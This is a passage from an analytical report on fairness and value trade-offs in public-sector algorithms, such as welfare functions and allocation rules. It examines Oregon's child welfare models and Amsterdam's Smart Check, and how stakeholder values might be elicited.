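| | Loss in group A | Loss in group B | Larger loss | Difference | Generalized Gini |
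|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 520 | 260 | 520 | 260 | 433 |
| Q | 653 | 260 | 653 | 393 | 522 |
| R | 520 | 285 | 520 | 235 | 442 |

Maximin, the rule that favours the worst-off group, selects the policy with the smallest "larger loss". This rules out Q, although Q was the county's response to group A's complaint about needless flags. Q makes each safe family in group A less likely to face an investigation, but the extra missed children outweigh that benefit. If the weight given to a missed child were below about 1.7, group A would be better off under Q.

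Maximin ranks P and R equally because group A fares the same under both, even though group B is worse off under R. A rule that minimises the difference between the groups ranks R above P, because it counts making the better-off group worse off as an improvement. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. The weighted sum had the same fault, since it ranked R above P once the penalty for each point of the FPR gap exceeded 3.

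The generalized Gini welfare function avoids both problems. It sorts the groups from worst-off to best-off and gives more weight to those at the bottom. With two groups, the formula for losses is

loss = *w*₁ × larger loss + *w*₂ × smaller loss, with *w*₁ greater than *w*₂ and both above zero

The last column of the table uses weights of two thirds and one third, and P ranks first. Equal weights would turn the formula into an ordinary sum, and putting all the weight on the larger loss would turn it into maximin. Siddique and colleagues explain that the function always ranks one option above another if it is better for everyone, and that the result doesn't depend on which group is called A. Moving a benefit from a better-off group to a worse-off one also improves the result, as long as the transfer is smaller than the difference between them.

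The best choice can also depend on the period over which welfare is measured. In an example from Siddique and colleagues, one person has already received 10 units and another has received none. One action would give the second person 10 more units, and another would give each person 5. With weights of 0.8 for the worse-off person and 0.2 for the better-off one, the equal split has the higher welfare when only the new units are counted, by 5 to 2. Over the whole period, giving all 10 units to the second person is better, by 10 to 7. Similarly, a county that assesses each year separately will overlook that the same neighbourhood had most of the needless investigations the year before.

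All of these functions need a common scale for comparing losses across groups, and they use averages, which hide differences within a group. Siddique and colleagues tested their method on simulated problems, including balancing populations of sea otters and abalone, so the results are weak evidence of how it would work in a public agency.

Buijsman uses the same concern for the worst-off to choose a statistical criterion. He recommends finding the most vulnerable group and prioritizing the measure that affects it most. Under P, missed children account for 400 of group A's loss and needless flags for 120, so his approach would put the false negative rate first. He also warns that a measure can harm the people it is meant to help. For example, if a bank has to lend to the same share of a poorer group as of a richer one, more people in the poorer group may get loans they can't repay.

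### A strict priority order

Apart from the moral arguments over lexical priority, a strict order is difficult to build into software that gives every option a single score.

No such score exists for two continuous values. To prove this by contradiction, suppose that safety and privacy each range from 0 to 1, that safety comes first, and that some formula gives a higher number to every better option.

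1. At any level of safety, the option with full privacy must score higher than the option with none. There is therefore an interval of numbers between their two scores.
2. The intervals for two levels of safety can't overlap, because every option at the safer level must score higher than every option at the other.
3. Each interval contains at least one fraction, so every level of safety has a fraction of its own.
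4. There are more points on a continuous scale than there are fractions. The formula is therefore impossible.

The proof doesn't apply when an agency counts whole cases. The example has 1,700 safe children, so there can be at most 1,700 needless flags. If one missed child counts as much as 1,701 needless flags, no reduction in needless flags can outweigh missing one more child, and the weighted sum reproduces the strict order exactly. Minimizing that sum means flagging all 2,000 children. The weight has to grow as the agency measures safety more finely, and no finite weight is enough for a continuous scale.

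Estimates of safety are also uncertain, so a strict order could turn on a difference that is only noise. The obvious remedy is to treat policies as tied on safety when they are close, say within five missed children. But this can produce a circle:

| | Children missed | Needless flags |
|---|---|---|
| First policy | 100 | 200 |
| Second policy | 104 | 150 |
| Third policy | 108 | 100 |

The second policy beats the first because the two tie on safety and the second makes fewer needless flags. The third beats the second for the same reason. But the first beats the third because it misses eight fewer children. Whichever policy the county adopts, another ranks above it under the county's own rule. The county can avoid this cycle by setting fixed bands for the number of missed children in advance, such as 100 to 104 and 105 to 109, but then a single missed child can decide the comparison or have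 no effect on it, depending on where the bands begin.

### Ranks and fixed shares

An agency with a limited supply of a service, such as shelter beds or home visits, can build its values into the rule for allocating it. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two common rules, both of which divide people into categories.

Under a ranked rule, the agency serves everyone in the top category, then everyone in the next, until it runs out of places. People above the category where this happens are certain to get a place, and people below it get nothing. Within that category, everyone has the same chance:

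chance = places left / people in the category

Under a weighted rule, each category gets a fixed share of the places:

chance = share × total places / people in the category, up to a maximum of 1

A category's share is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The ranked rule puts need first, while the weighted rule gives every category some share.

Suppose a voluntary programme has 100 places for 2,000 families, 1,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B. The county puts 200 families in a high-need category, 150 from group A and 50 from group B. The weighted rule gives 70 percent of the places to this category and 30 percent to the other families.

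| | High-need families served | Group A served | Group B served | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked rule | 100 of 200 | 7.5% | 2.5% | 3.0 |
| Weighted rule | 70 of 200 | 6.7% | 3.3% | 2.0 |

The weighted rule reduces the disparity between the groups, but 30 high-need families lose their places to families with less need. Which rule is better depends on how much more the high-need families would benefit.

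If more money raised the number of places from 100 to 1,100, the ranked rule would serve 57.5 percent of group A and 52.5 percent of group B. The gap between the groups would stay at five percentage points, but the ratio would fall from 3 to 1.1. Moon and Guha argue that officials who look only at the gap may therefore think a policy acceptable when people waiting for help see others with a much better chance. This is a plausible guess about how people compare their chances, but the paper's formulas can't confirm it.

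Moon and Guha applied both rules to shelter data from a large North American city in October 2024. They assumed that the agency gave families priority over single adults, and they compared results for refugees with those for everyone else. With housing for only 5 percent of people in shelters, the ranked rule housed 5.5 percent of refugees and 4.4 percent of the others, giving refugees a 26 percent better chance of being housed. Weights of 0.7 for families and 0.3 for single adults reduced this advantage to 13 percent. Neither rule uses refugee status, so the disparity arises only because the mix of families and single adults differs between the two groups.

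They also say that relative disparities under a ranked rule can become arbitrarily large as resources become scarce, but the ratio becomes extreme only if one group is almost absent from the top category. In the example of 2,000 families, the ratio is 3 whether the county has 10 places or 200, because all the places go to the top category and the ratio depends on that category's make-up. When one group is almost absent from that category, a small change in budget can change the ratio a lot. If 40 percent of one group and 1 percent of another receive help, one more percentage point for each leaves the gap at 39 points but cuts the ratio from 40 to about 20.

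A fixed share can exceed the number of families in its category. If the programme had 400 places, the high-need category would be entitled to 280 but would contain only 200 families. Under Moon and Guha's simplest version of the rule, the other 80 places would go unused, so an agency would need a rule for reassigning them. Some agencies set shares by ethnicity to guarantee representation, but racial shares in the United States face the same legal objection as racial thresholds.

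### Separate indicators

An agency can also refuse to combine its values by formula. In *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness*, Lee, Floridi and Singh propose Key Ethics Indicators, which are measures made for one particular decision instead of taken from a standard list. Each model gets a set of results,

(indicator 1, indicator 2, ..., indicator *n*)

and people compare the sets directly.

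In this procedure, the agency first defines what ethical success would mean, including any rights at stake. It then identifies the inequalities and biases that affect the outcome and considers how to reduce them, which may mean changing how staff work instead of changing the model. Next, it turns its aims into measurable indicators, builds several models, compares them and picks the one that best fits its values. For a lender, the indicators might be the total expected value of its loans and the share of Black applicants it refuses. The table of P, Q and R at the start of this section is a small example for child welfare. A county could add to it the number of confidential records each model uses.

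This method relies on people making a sound overall judgement once they see the figures. It doesn't require officials to invent an exchange rate between safety and privacy. But it offers little help with the final choice, as Buijsman points out. Two managers could look at the same table and choose differently without breaking any rule. A manager could also decide first and then emphasise whichever indicator supports the decision.

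Supporters may reply that the figures are meant to improve the discussion. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) describes work with employees of Kiva, a non-profit lending platform, on a set of fairness indicators that stakeholders could each understand from their own point of view. The aim was to help stakeholders work together on improvements without having to agree completely. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) sets out six value-laden decisions behind a prediction-based system, including the choice of fairness criterion. It comes with a web application that plots fairness against the decision-maker's own goals, so that people can see the figures as they debate the options.

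Officials who judge by indicators can still use a weighted sum to check whether their choices are consistent. Suppose they choose P but also say that a missed child is ten times as bad as a needless flag. With that weighting, the sum of errors is 1,380 under P and 1,355 under R, and R has no FPR gap either. The officials must either change their choice or explain what else they considered, such as the FNR gap or the 85 extra cases that R would send to investigators.

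## Fairness corrections tried in Oregon and Amsterdam

Few agencies have tried to make a tool meet a fairness criterion. In American child welfare, according to Purdy and Glass, developers outside Oregon either ignored fairness between groups or measured it and left the tool unchanged. Oregon's Department of Human Services tried to make its tool fairer by adjusting the thresholds of a finished model, and the city of Amsterdam by adjusting the data used to train its model. Oregon later paused its model, and Amsterdam abandoned its own after a live pilot.

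### Oregon's reunification model

Oregon's model estimates the risk that a child's return home from foster care will fail. About 17 percent of returns failed within a year. Only 36 percent of children who had been in care for 90 days went home during the following year, and staff decisions had little to do with the estimated risk. Of the children in the lowest risk tier, 40 percent went home, compared with 32 percent of those in the highest. Purdy and Glass hoped that the scores would help staff send more children home safely.

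The model used more than 500 variables from child welfare records and, unlike the AFST, included the child's racial group. Three thresholds divided its predictions into scores from 1 to 4. The middle threshold was the average predicted probability, so a score of 3 or 4 meant above-average risk.

The developers compared Black children, Native American children, white children, and a combined group of Hispanic, Pacific Islander and Asian children. Some groups were too small to analyse alone, so the developers merged each with the group whose failure rate was most similar. This could hide differences within the combined group.

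### Why Oregon chose equal error rates

A work group helped choose the criterion. Its members included caseworkers, managers, state lawyers, foster parents and current and former foster youth, but the published list does not include parents whose children were in care. The group settled on error rate balance, which means equality in both error rates.

Purdy and Glass rejected equal selection rates because an agency could achieve them by sending children home only to well-prepared families in one group and to a mixture of prepared and unprepared families in another. They also rejected equalising just one error rate. That would suit a bank, because every applicant wants the loan, but some children are better off at home and others in care, so both errors matter.

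Equal predictive values were harder to dismiss. Purdy and Glass argue that this criterion allows a model to use race wherever race improves its predictions, whereas error rate balance discourages the use of race as a stand-in for the outcome. They accept that their choice has a drawback, because if the same score means a different risk for each group, staff may start adjusting for race when they read it. The developers proposed to address this in staff training, but it is hard to see what trainers could say, since staff who made the adjustment would be interpreting the scores correctly.

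### How Oregon corrected the scores

To measure how far the model was from equality, the developers divided the smaller false positive rate by the larger for each pair of groups, and did the same for false negative rates. The lowest of the 12 ratios for the four groups was the model's fairness score, with 1 meaning perfect equality. Before the correction, the score was 0.68 at the low threshold, 0.61 at the middle one and 0.59 at the high one.

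They then gave each group its own thresholds. A program searched for the values that minimised

(1 − *w*) × (1 − fairness score) + *w* × share of children whose risk score changes

When *w* was 0, the program optimized only for equality, and when *w* was 1, it left the thresholds unchanged. The developers tried 101 values of *w*, each on 200 random samples containing one reunification per child. They ruled out methods that reach exact equality by assigning some scores at random, because the people they consulted would not accept leaving a child's score to chance. Even the most equal thresholds changed fewer than 5 percent of scores, so the developers chose those.

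The table shows the effect at the middle threshold. The last column follows from the error rates and each group's failure rate.

| | Threshold | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 12.8% → 14.6% | 34.0% → 29.4% | 35.2% → 38.3% | 33% → 35% |
| Native American | 12.8% → 13.5% | 31.0% → 28.7% | 32.5% → 34.3% | 35% → 36% |
| White | 12.8% → 12.4% | 27.9% → 28.7% | 39.0% → 38.1% | 31% → 31% |
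| Hispanic, Pacific Islander or Asian | 12.8% → 11.0% | 20.6% → 25.2% | 38.1% → 32.4% | 33% → 31% |

The fairness score rose to 0.83, 0.82 and 0.87 at the three thresholds. At the middle threshold, overall accuracy fell only from 71 to 70 percent. Most of the improvement at that threshold was in false positive rates, where the widest gap between groups shrank from 13.4 points to 4.2. The widest gap in false negative rates shrank only from 6.5 points to 5.9.

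The correction also shifted errors from some families to others. The tool gave a high score to fewer Black children whose reunification would have succeeded, but it missed more of those whose reunification would fail. The reverse happened for the Hispanic, Pacific Islander and Asian group. Before the correction, flags were right about a third of the time for both groups. Afterwards they were right 35 percent of the time for Black children and 31 percent for the other group, as one would expect from Chouldechova's formula. Calibration between the groups also got worse.

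Purdy and Glass accept that separate thresholds treat groups differently, but argue that other corrections do too, through hidden changes to the model. They add that the different treatment serves the department's commitment to equity.

The results in the table may be too favourable, because the developers tested the new thresholds on the same children they had used to set them. They did not split the data because Black children made up only about 5 percent of the reunifications, and a split would have left too few of them to measure error rates reliably. Purdy and Glass add that the data covered every reunification in the period, so the results did not need to generalise to a wider population. But staff would have used the tool on future children, for whom its error rates might differ.

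Nobody found out whether they did. Ho and Burke (2022) reported in *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* that the department had paused the reunification pilot months earlier because of inadequate data. The department's spokesman, Jake Sunderland, did not expect the pilot to resume soon.

### The end of Oregon's hotline tool

The same article was mainly about a different model, the Safety at Screening Tool, which Oregon's hotline staff had used since December 2018. The state based it on the AFST but used only child welfare records. According to a 2019 report by Oregon's Department of Human Services (DHS), the tool gave each child two scores from 1 to 4. One estimated the chance of removal within two years if staff assigned the hotline report for investigation, and the other estimated the chance of a later investigation if they did not.

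The department wanted to make screening more accurate. Staff had assigned 51 percent of reports in 2018, and in past data a child was removed within two years after 13 percent of assigned reports and 8 percent of the rest. The department also wanted to avoid repeating bias in its records. It judged that leaving race out would not achieve this, so the hotline tool used error rate balance and separate thresholds as well.

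Oregon DHS's *Safety at Screening Research Brief* predicted that the disproportionate placement of children of colour would fall by December 2019. But the state was merging its local hotlines into one at the time, and it hired about 70 percent of the new hotline's staff from outside child welfare. The brief says it might be hard to isolate the effect of any one change. Equal error rates would not guarantee fewer placements anyway, because they constrain how a tool's mistakes are distributed across groups, and staff still make the final decision.

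On May 19, 2022, the department's deputy director told staff that they would stop using the tool at the end of June. The announcement came weeks after the Associated Press had reported on racial disparities in the AFST and US Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon had asked the department about bias. Sunderland denied any connection with the coverage. He told Willamette Week that the state had decided in 2021 to replace its screening process (*Oregon Department of Human Services to End Its Use of Child Abuse Risk Algorithm*, 2022). The new process, Structured Decision Making, uses information about the particular family, and he said the department could not add a score based on aggregate data.

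This explains why the two didn't fit together but not why the department preferred the new process. Officials said the new process would lead to more racially equitable decisions, but Sunderland would not tell Ho and Burke about any disparities behind the change. The closure is therefore weak evidence for or against the fairness correction.

In Structured Decision Making, staff use a set assessment to decide whether a report needs a visit and how soon. Kristen Khamnohack, who managed the hotline, presented it as a way to make decisions more consistent, accurate and equitable. The state was still using it in February 2024, the date of Oregon DHS's manual for hotline staff, *SDM Screening and Response Time Assessment* (2024). According to Oregon Child Welfare, staff documented 97,058 reports in 2025 and assigned 47,298 of them, or 49 percent. That is close to the 2018 share, but the overall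 share doesn't show whether staff now choose the right reports or treat racial groups more equally.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Dutch authorities had recently caused a national scandal by wrongly accusing nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm, and the city wanted to show that it could do better.

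Caseworkers check every application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city adviser, reported in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped that replacing the caseworkers' first check with a model would let it investigate fewer people but find errors in a larger share of their cases.

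The most detailed account of the model is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Lighthouse, a non-profit newsroom, wrote tests, and city staff ran them on confidential data and returned the totals. The model used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses, but not nationality, gender, age or postcode. Its developers chose a type of model that lets people see how each input affects the result, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

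The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The table gives Lighthouse's figures for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
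| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The second row favours non-Dutch applicants in one sense, because the model flagged them on stronger grounds. The other rows all show a heavier burden on them. The city chose to equalise the measure in the third row, which it called the false positive share, to spread the harm of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the second row's measure as too concerned with efficiency.

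The false positive share, which is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, divides the number of wrongly flagged people by everyone in the group, including those whose applications did need investigation. The figures above imply that about 47 percent of Dutch applicants and 60 percent of the others needed investigation. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to the Dutch level of 13.7 percent, non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate would still have been more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, at 34 percent compared with 26 percent.

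The first model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which agencies rarely do before introducing a tool. The caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### Reweighting the training data

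Amsterdam tried to correct only the disparities by nationality. It used reweighting, which makes some past cases count for more than others when a model learns. The developers sorted the training cases by whether the applicant had a Western nationality and whether the case had been worth investigating. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to those of Western applicants and less to those of non-Western applicants. They did the opposite for cases not worth investigating, then retrained the model.

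The invented figures below show how this works, using a common way to set the weights.

| | Cases | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

Each weight is the number of cases expected if nationality made no difference, divided by the actual number. In the original data, 40 percent of Western cases and 60 percent of non-Western cases were worth investigating. After weighting, both figures are 50 percent. Nationality is not an input to the model, but the weighting makes proxies for it, such as the number of past addresses, less useful for prediction.

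Reweighting makes sense if the original difference came from biased investigators. If the difference was real, the model learns something false from the weights. Reweighting also equalises the false positive share only indirectly, so developers have to retrain the model and check the result. Purdy and Glass had rejected a related method, rebalancing the outcomes across groups, because it would have worked against equal error rates.

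The correction seemed to succeed at first. Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants disappeared. In internal tests, the city found the model 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the share of flags that were wrong now differed much more between the groups. Men were as likely as before to be wrongly flagged, and full-time parents were at a greater disadvantage. The city later said it had not checked for bias based on parenthood.

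### The live pilot

*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, dates the pilot from April to July 2023, while Lighthouse dates it from June to August. The model screened nearly 1,600 real applications. An enforcement officer checked each flagged application before a colleague began a full investigation, and a third employee made the final decision on the benefit.

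The disparities reappeared in the opposite direction. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that warranted investigation.

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports' summary of its investigation, instead puts the end of the project in autumn 2024. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte. In 2026 the register still listed Smart Check as out of use. The entry still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process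 on almost all sensitive characteristics, a claim based on tests from before the pilot.

### What the teams could have known

Because base rates differed between groups, both teams could have predicted that their corrections would make predictive values less equal. Oregon's developers knew this, measured the loss and published it. In Amsterdam, the difference between groups in how often flags were wrong grew for the same reason. A better model might have reduced this difference but could hardly have removed it. The city had at least considered this measure and decided that it mattered less.

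The excess investigations had another cause, which the city could have spotted before the pilot. More than half of its training cases were worth investigating, because they came from people whom caseworkers already suspected. In the ordinary process, caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people. If 7 percent is also the share who need investigation, and applicants otherwise resemble the training cases, a score of 0.56 from a model trained on data split evenly between cases that were and weren't worth investigating corresponds to about a 9 percent chance that an applicant needs investigation. Lighthouse thinks the threshold was too low and that raising it would easily have fixed this part of the problem.

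Oregon's reunification model had a similar weakness. Its developers trained it on children who had gone home but meant staff to use it on every child who had been in care for 90 days. Most of those children would not go home within a year, and they may have differed from the children who did in ways the records didn't show. When the developers compared scores, 39 percent of all children who had been in care for 90 days scored 3 or 4, compared with 32 percent of the children who had gone home. They could not check whether the scores were right for children who had stayed in care.

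Poor labels probably made both tools worse, although nobody has measured by how much. Amsterdam admitted that staff could interpret "investigation-worthy" subjectively. Sennay Ghebreab, whose university laboratory advised the city, warned that a model trained on past investigations would learn the investigators' biases. Oregon's tool predicted a return to care, an outcome that depended partly on officials' own decisions.

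The reversal in Amsterdam is the hardest failure to explain. Chance may account for part of it. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of the men, or 120. A share 22 percent higher for women would mean 146 wrongly flagged women. Even if the model treated men and women alike, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear about 8 percent of the time. The applicants of 2023 may also have differed from those of 2021, so weights that suited the old data could have overcorrected. Lighthouse offers no firm explanation, and finding one now is difficult because the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

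Amsterdam couldn't have foreseen the direction of the new bias, but it could have looked for it more safely by running a second trial without consequences, on new applications, before the corrected model led to any investigations. Oregon could similarly have set its thresholds using data from earlier reunifications and tested them on later ones, at least for the larger groups.

### Disagreement about why Smart Check failed

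Groot Wassink said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing after a pilot that showed "enormous bias" in the algorithm. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, agreed that the city could not be certain the model didn't discriminate, but he and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. Bodaar later said that the city had perhaps been wrong to start with such a complicated system, and that it would not use AI to assess welfare applicants again.

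Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city, thought more time would not have helped. Before the pilot, he warned officials that the model could still be unfair to migrant women, or to those in certain postcodes, even if it became less biased against migrants overall. He said such biases would be hard to detect. The results for parents partly support him, since a correction aimed at nationality made matters worse for a group the city hadn't examined. Better test results would not have resolved two other objections. De Zwart doubted that a city should judge people's future behaviour from past data at all, and the Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, had asked the city in 2022 to drop the experiment.

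Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, says that by stopping, the city chose to return to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. His point is fair, although the pilot gave the city no reason to think that the model was less biased than the caseworkers. Jiahao Chen, an ethical AI consultant who was not part of the project, notes that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. Amsterdam promised a report on bias in their decisions, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

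## Who should set the weights

A work group helped choose the fairness criterion in Oregon, while the city chose it in Amsterdam. Neither arrangement is obviously right, because the people who understand a tool best are seldom accountable to voters or affected by its mistakes.

### Six candidates

| Who | What they know best | Whom they answer to | What they stand to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | How each setting changes the errors | The agency that pays them | Reputation and contracts |
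| Agency heads | Caseloads, budgets and legal duties | Elected officials | Their jobs, especially after a child's death |
| Legislators | What voters will accept | Voters | Elections |
| Caseworkers | What investigators find in homes | Supervisors | Time, and blame for a bad decision |
| Affected families | What an investigation or a missed danger does to them | Nobody | Their children, or their own safety |
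| The general public | Little about child welfare | Nobody | Taxes and, for some, an investigation |

Developers know how a lower threshold changes the error rates, but they can't work out from this how bad each error is. Thoma, in *Social Science, Policy and Democracy*, imagines a researcher who builds a measure of national well-being from her own moral intuitions and reading, and a government that then follows that measure. Nobody elected her, the public can't inspect her reasoning, and she probably knows no more about values than other citizens do. A developer who alone picks a tool's target is in much the same position.

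Agency heads and caseworkers know the work, but they are more likely to be blamed for a child's death than for a needless investigation. A score can make this worse. Workers in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022) feared that if they disagreed with a high score and a child died, people would hold the score against them.

Legislators have the best claim to settle disputes about values for everyone, but they can't manage the details. A law that fixed the AFST's cut-off at 18 could have quite different effects once the developers retrained the model. Legislators are better placed to set limits, such as Pennsylvania's rule on CPS reports.

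Families have the most at stake, but they don't all want the same thing. A mother who has been through a needless investigation and a child who needed one but never got it would set the threshold for investigating differently, and the child is much less likely to be consulted. The general public includes everyone, but most people will never face an investigation and can easily outvote those who do.

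### Interviews about a child welfare tool

One way to find out what people value is to show them a tool's decisions and ask what they think. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, built an interface for people without technical training and tested it with 12 participants. Eight were social work students, five of whom had experience as social workers, and four were parents. The researchers used artificial data modelled on Allegheny's and reduced the AFST's scores to "high risk" and "low risk".

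Each participant spent about 90 minutes on a video call, thinking aloud. They first went through 14 pairs of reports without seeing any predictions, and said whether the tool should give both reports in a pair the same label or treat only one as high-risk. They then looked at random pairs with the predictions showing and pointed out any that seemed unfair. Another screen arranged all the reports by similarity to a chosen one, and participants could change how much each fact counted towards similarity. Finally, they compared the tool's performance across whatever groups concerned them.

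The researchers also asked whether a fair tool should meet three conditions for each of five characteristics: the child's age and gender, the family's race and use of public assistance, and the alleged perpetrator's gender.

| Condition | Support across all five characteristics | Support for race | Support for the child's age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 66.7% | 8 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Equal selection rates | 43.3% | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
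| Leaving the characteristic out of the model | 41.7% | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

Equal error rates came first, but many participants opposed making the tool worse for one group to match another, which may be an agency's only way to equalise both rates. They wanted the tool to be equally accurate for every group and highly accurate for all, so some of the support for equal error rates was a wish for a better tool. One of the four who opposed equal error rates, a student with casework experience, wanted to know where the tool was less accurate so that staff could find out why.

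Participants were unanimous on only one of the 14 pairs, in which one report contained a more serious allegation. All but one gave priority to a family with more previous referrals. When the reports differed only in the child's age, six participants would have put the younger child first and five would have treated the two alike. Some argued that a small child can't tell anyone what is happening, while others thought age alone should make no difference. The students and the parents did not clearly differ in their patterns of answers.

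For ethical reasons, Cheng and colleagues did not interview children or parents who had dealt with Allegheny's child welfare system. The study had only 12 participants, so its percentages can't show what parents or social workers in general believe. The reasons participants gave are more useful, because a county could use them to write better questions for a larger group.

### A survey experiment on public values

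In *Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence*, Schiff, Schiff and Pierson asked a narrower question of 1,460 American adults, recruited in June 2019 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each respondent read one of eight short texts, chosen at random. Four described a child welfare department using an algorithm to predict abuse or neglect, and four described a court using one to predict which detainees would miss their trials. In each setting, one text mentioned no problem, and the other three each described bias, a lack of transparency or a lack of human responsiveness.

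Respondents then rated the government's use of the algorithm on three scales from −10 to 10. The table shows how much each problem lowered the average rating, compared with the texts that mentioned no problem.

| Problem | Feelings about the algorithm's use | Trust in its decisions | Expected quality of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 1.50 | 1.33 | 1.58 |
| Lack of transparency | 1.09 | 0.84 | 1.05 |
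| Lack of human responsiveness | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.73 |

The effect of bias on feelings and expected quality was about a third of a standard deviation. The overall order of the three values was the same for liberals and conservatives, although conservatives generally felt more favourable towards the algorithms. Schiff and colleagues expected people to react more strongly when the algorithm affected children than when it affected detainees, but found no statistically significant difference.

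Bias lowered the ratings by about half a point more than a lack of transparency did, but each estimate has a standard error of nearly 0.4 points, so their order could be due to chance. The difference between bias and a lack of human responsiveness is more certain. The website's users also tend to be younger and more liberal than Americans in general, and more of them are male.

For an agency setting weights, the bigger limitation is that respondents never had to trade one value against another. Each reacted to at most one problem, and the strength of the reaction depends partly on how severe the text made that problem sound. Child safety and family privacy were not among the values tested. The results suggest that a county will lose public support if its tool appears biased, but the county can't use them to determine how many needless investigations are as bad as missing one child in danger.

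### Learning weights from people's choices

People may find it easier to choose between two options than to put a number on how much a value matters. A program can work out which weights would explain their choices. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) develops such a method for groups of people who weigh the same values differently.

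For each pair of options, people say which does better on each value and which they prefer overall. The program uses the first set of answers to learn how each option scores on each value, and the second to learn the weights. It groups people with similar preferences and finds one set of weights for each group, instead of averaging everyone's weights.

A standard formula connects the weights to the choices. If *d* is the weighted score of option A minus that of option B, then

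chance of choosing A = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*))

Suppose policy A scores 3 on safety and 1 on privacy, while policy B scores 1 and 2. A person who gives safety a weight of 0.6 and privacy 0.4 values A at 2.2 and B at 1.4, so the formula predicts a 69 percent chance that they choose A. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the values are 1.4 and 1.8, and the chance falls to 40 percent. The program adjusts the scores and weights until its predictions fit the recorded choices.

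So far, the researchers have tested this version only on two simulated societies. In one, 15 artificial agents had five ways of weighing professionalism against saving lives at all costs during a fire. In the other, 28 agents had 14 ways of weighing three values for a self-driving car: reaching its destination, safety and comfort. The program correctly predicted about 97 percent of the first society's overall preferences and 91 percent of the second's on comparisons outside its training data.

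It identified four or five groups of firefighters, close to the true number. But it sorted the 14 kinds of car agent into only four to six groups, so people with unusual weights could be placed in a larger group whose values they don't share.

Real people would be harder to model. The simulated agents had fixed weights of the kind the program was looking for, while a parent may have no settled view until someone asks. The program also needs many answers. It started with 100 comparisons from each agent, and each comparison required one answer about the overall preference and one about each value. At that rate, a county with five values would need 600 answers per person, before any of the follow-up questions the method also uses. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say they need to ask fewer questions before anyone can use the method in practice. They tested an earlier version, for one-off decisions,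 on real-world data.

The method also assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ only in how much it matters to them. Cheng and colleagues' participants disagreed about what fairness requires, so a county would have to treat equal selection rates and equal error rates as separate values. The program also adds the values up with fixed weights, and any weighted sum can miss some reasonable compromises.

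### Why the answers are hard to combine

Even in a well-designed study, participants may answer a different question from the one the researchers meant to ask. Cheng and colleagues found that participants understood questions about equal rates in three ways. Some thought the question was whether equal rates would be enough to make a tool fair, others whether a tool could be fair without them, and others whether a tool should have to achieve them. One parent thought similar selection rates would be ideal but answered "no" to equal rates because a fair tool "does not have to" achieve them. This parent might have answered "yes" to a differently worded question.

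When people disagree, an average of their answers may be close to what the majority wants and far from what everyone else wants. Suppose a county asks 100 people how much worse it is to miss a child in danger than to investigate a safe family. Eighty say nine times as bad, which implies investigating when the probability of danger reaches 10 percent. The other 20, who live where investigators visit most often, say the two errors are equally bad, which implies a threshold of 50 percent. The average answer is 7.4 times, for a threshold of 12 percent. If the county averages the thresholds instead, it gets 18 percent, and if it takes the median, it gets 10 percent. The county has to choose among these methods, and none gives a threshold close to the 50 percent implied by the 20 people's answer.

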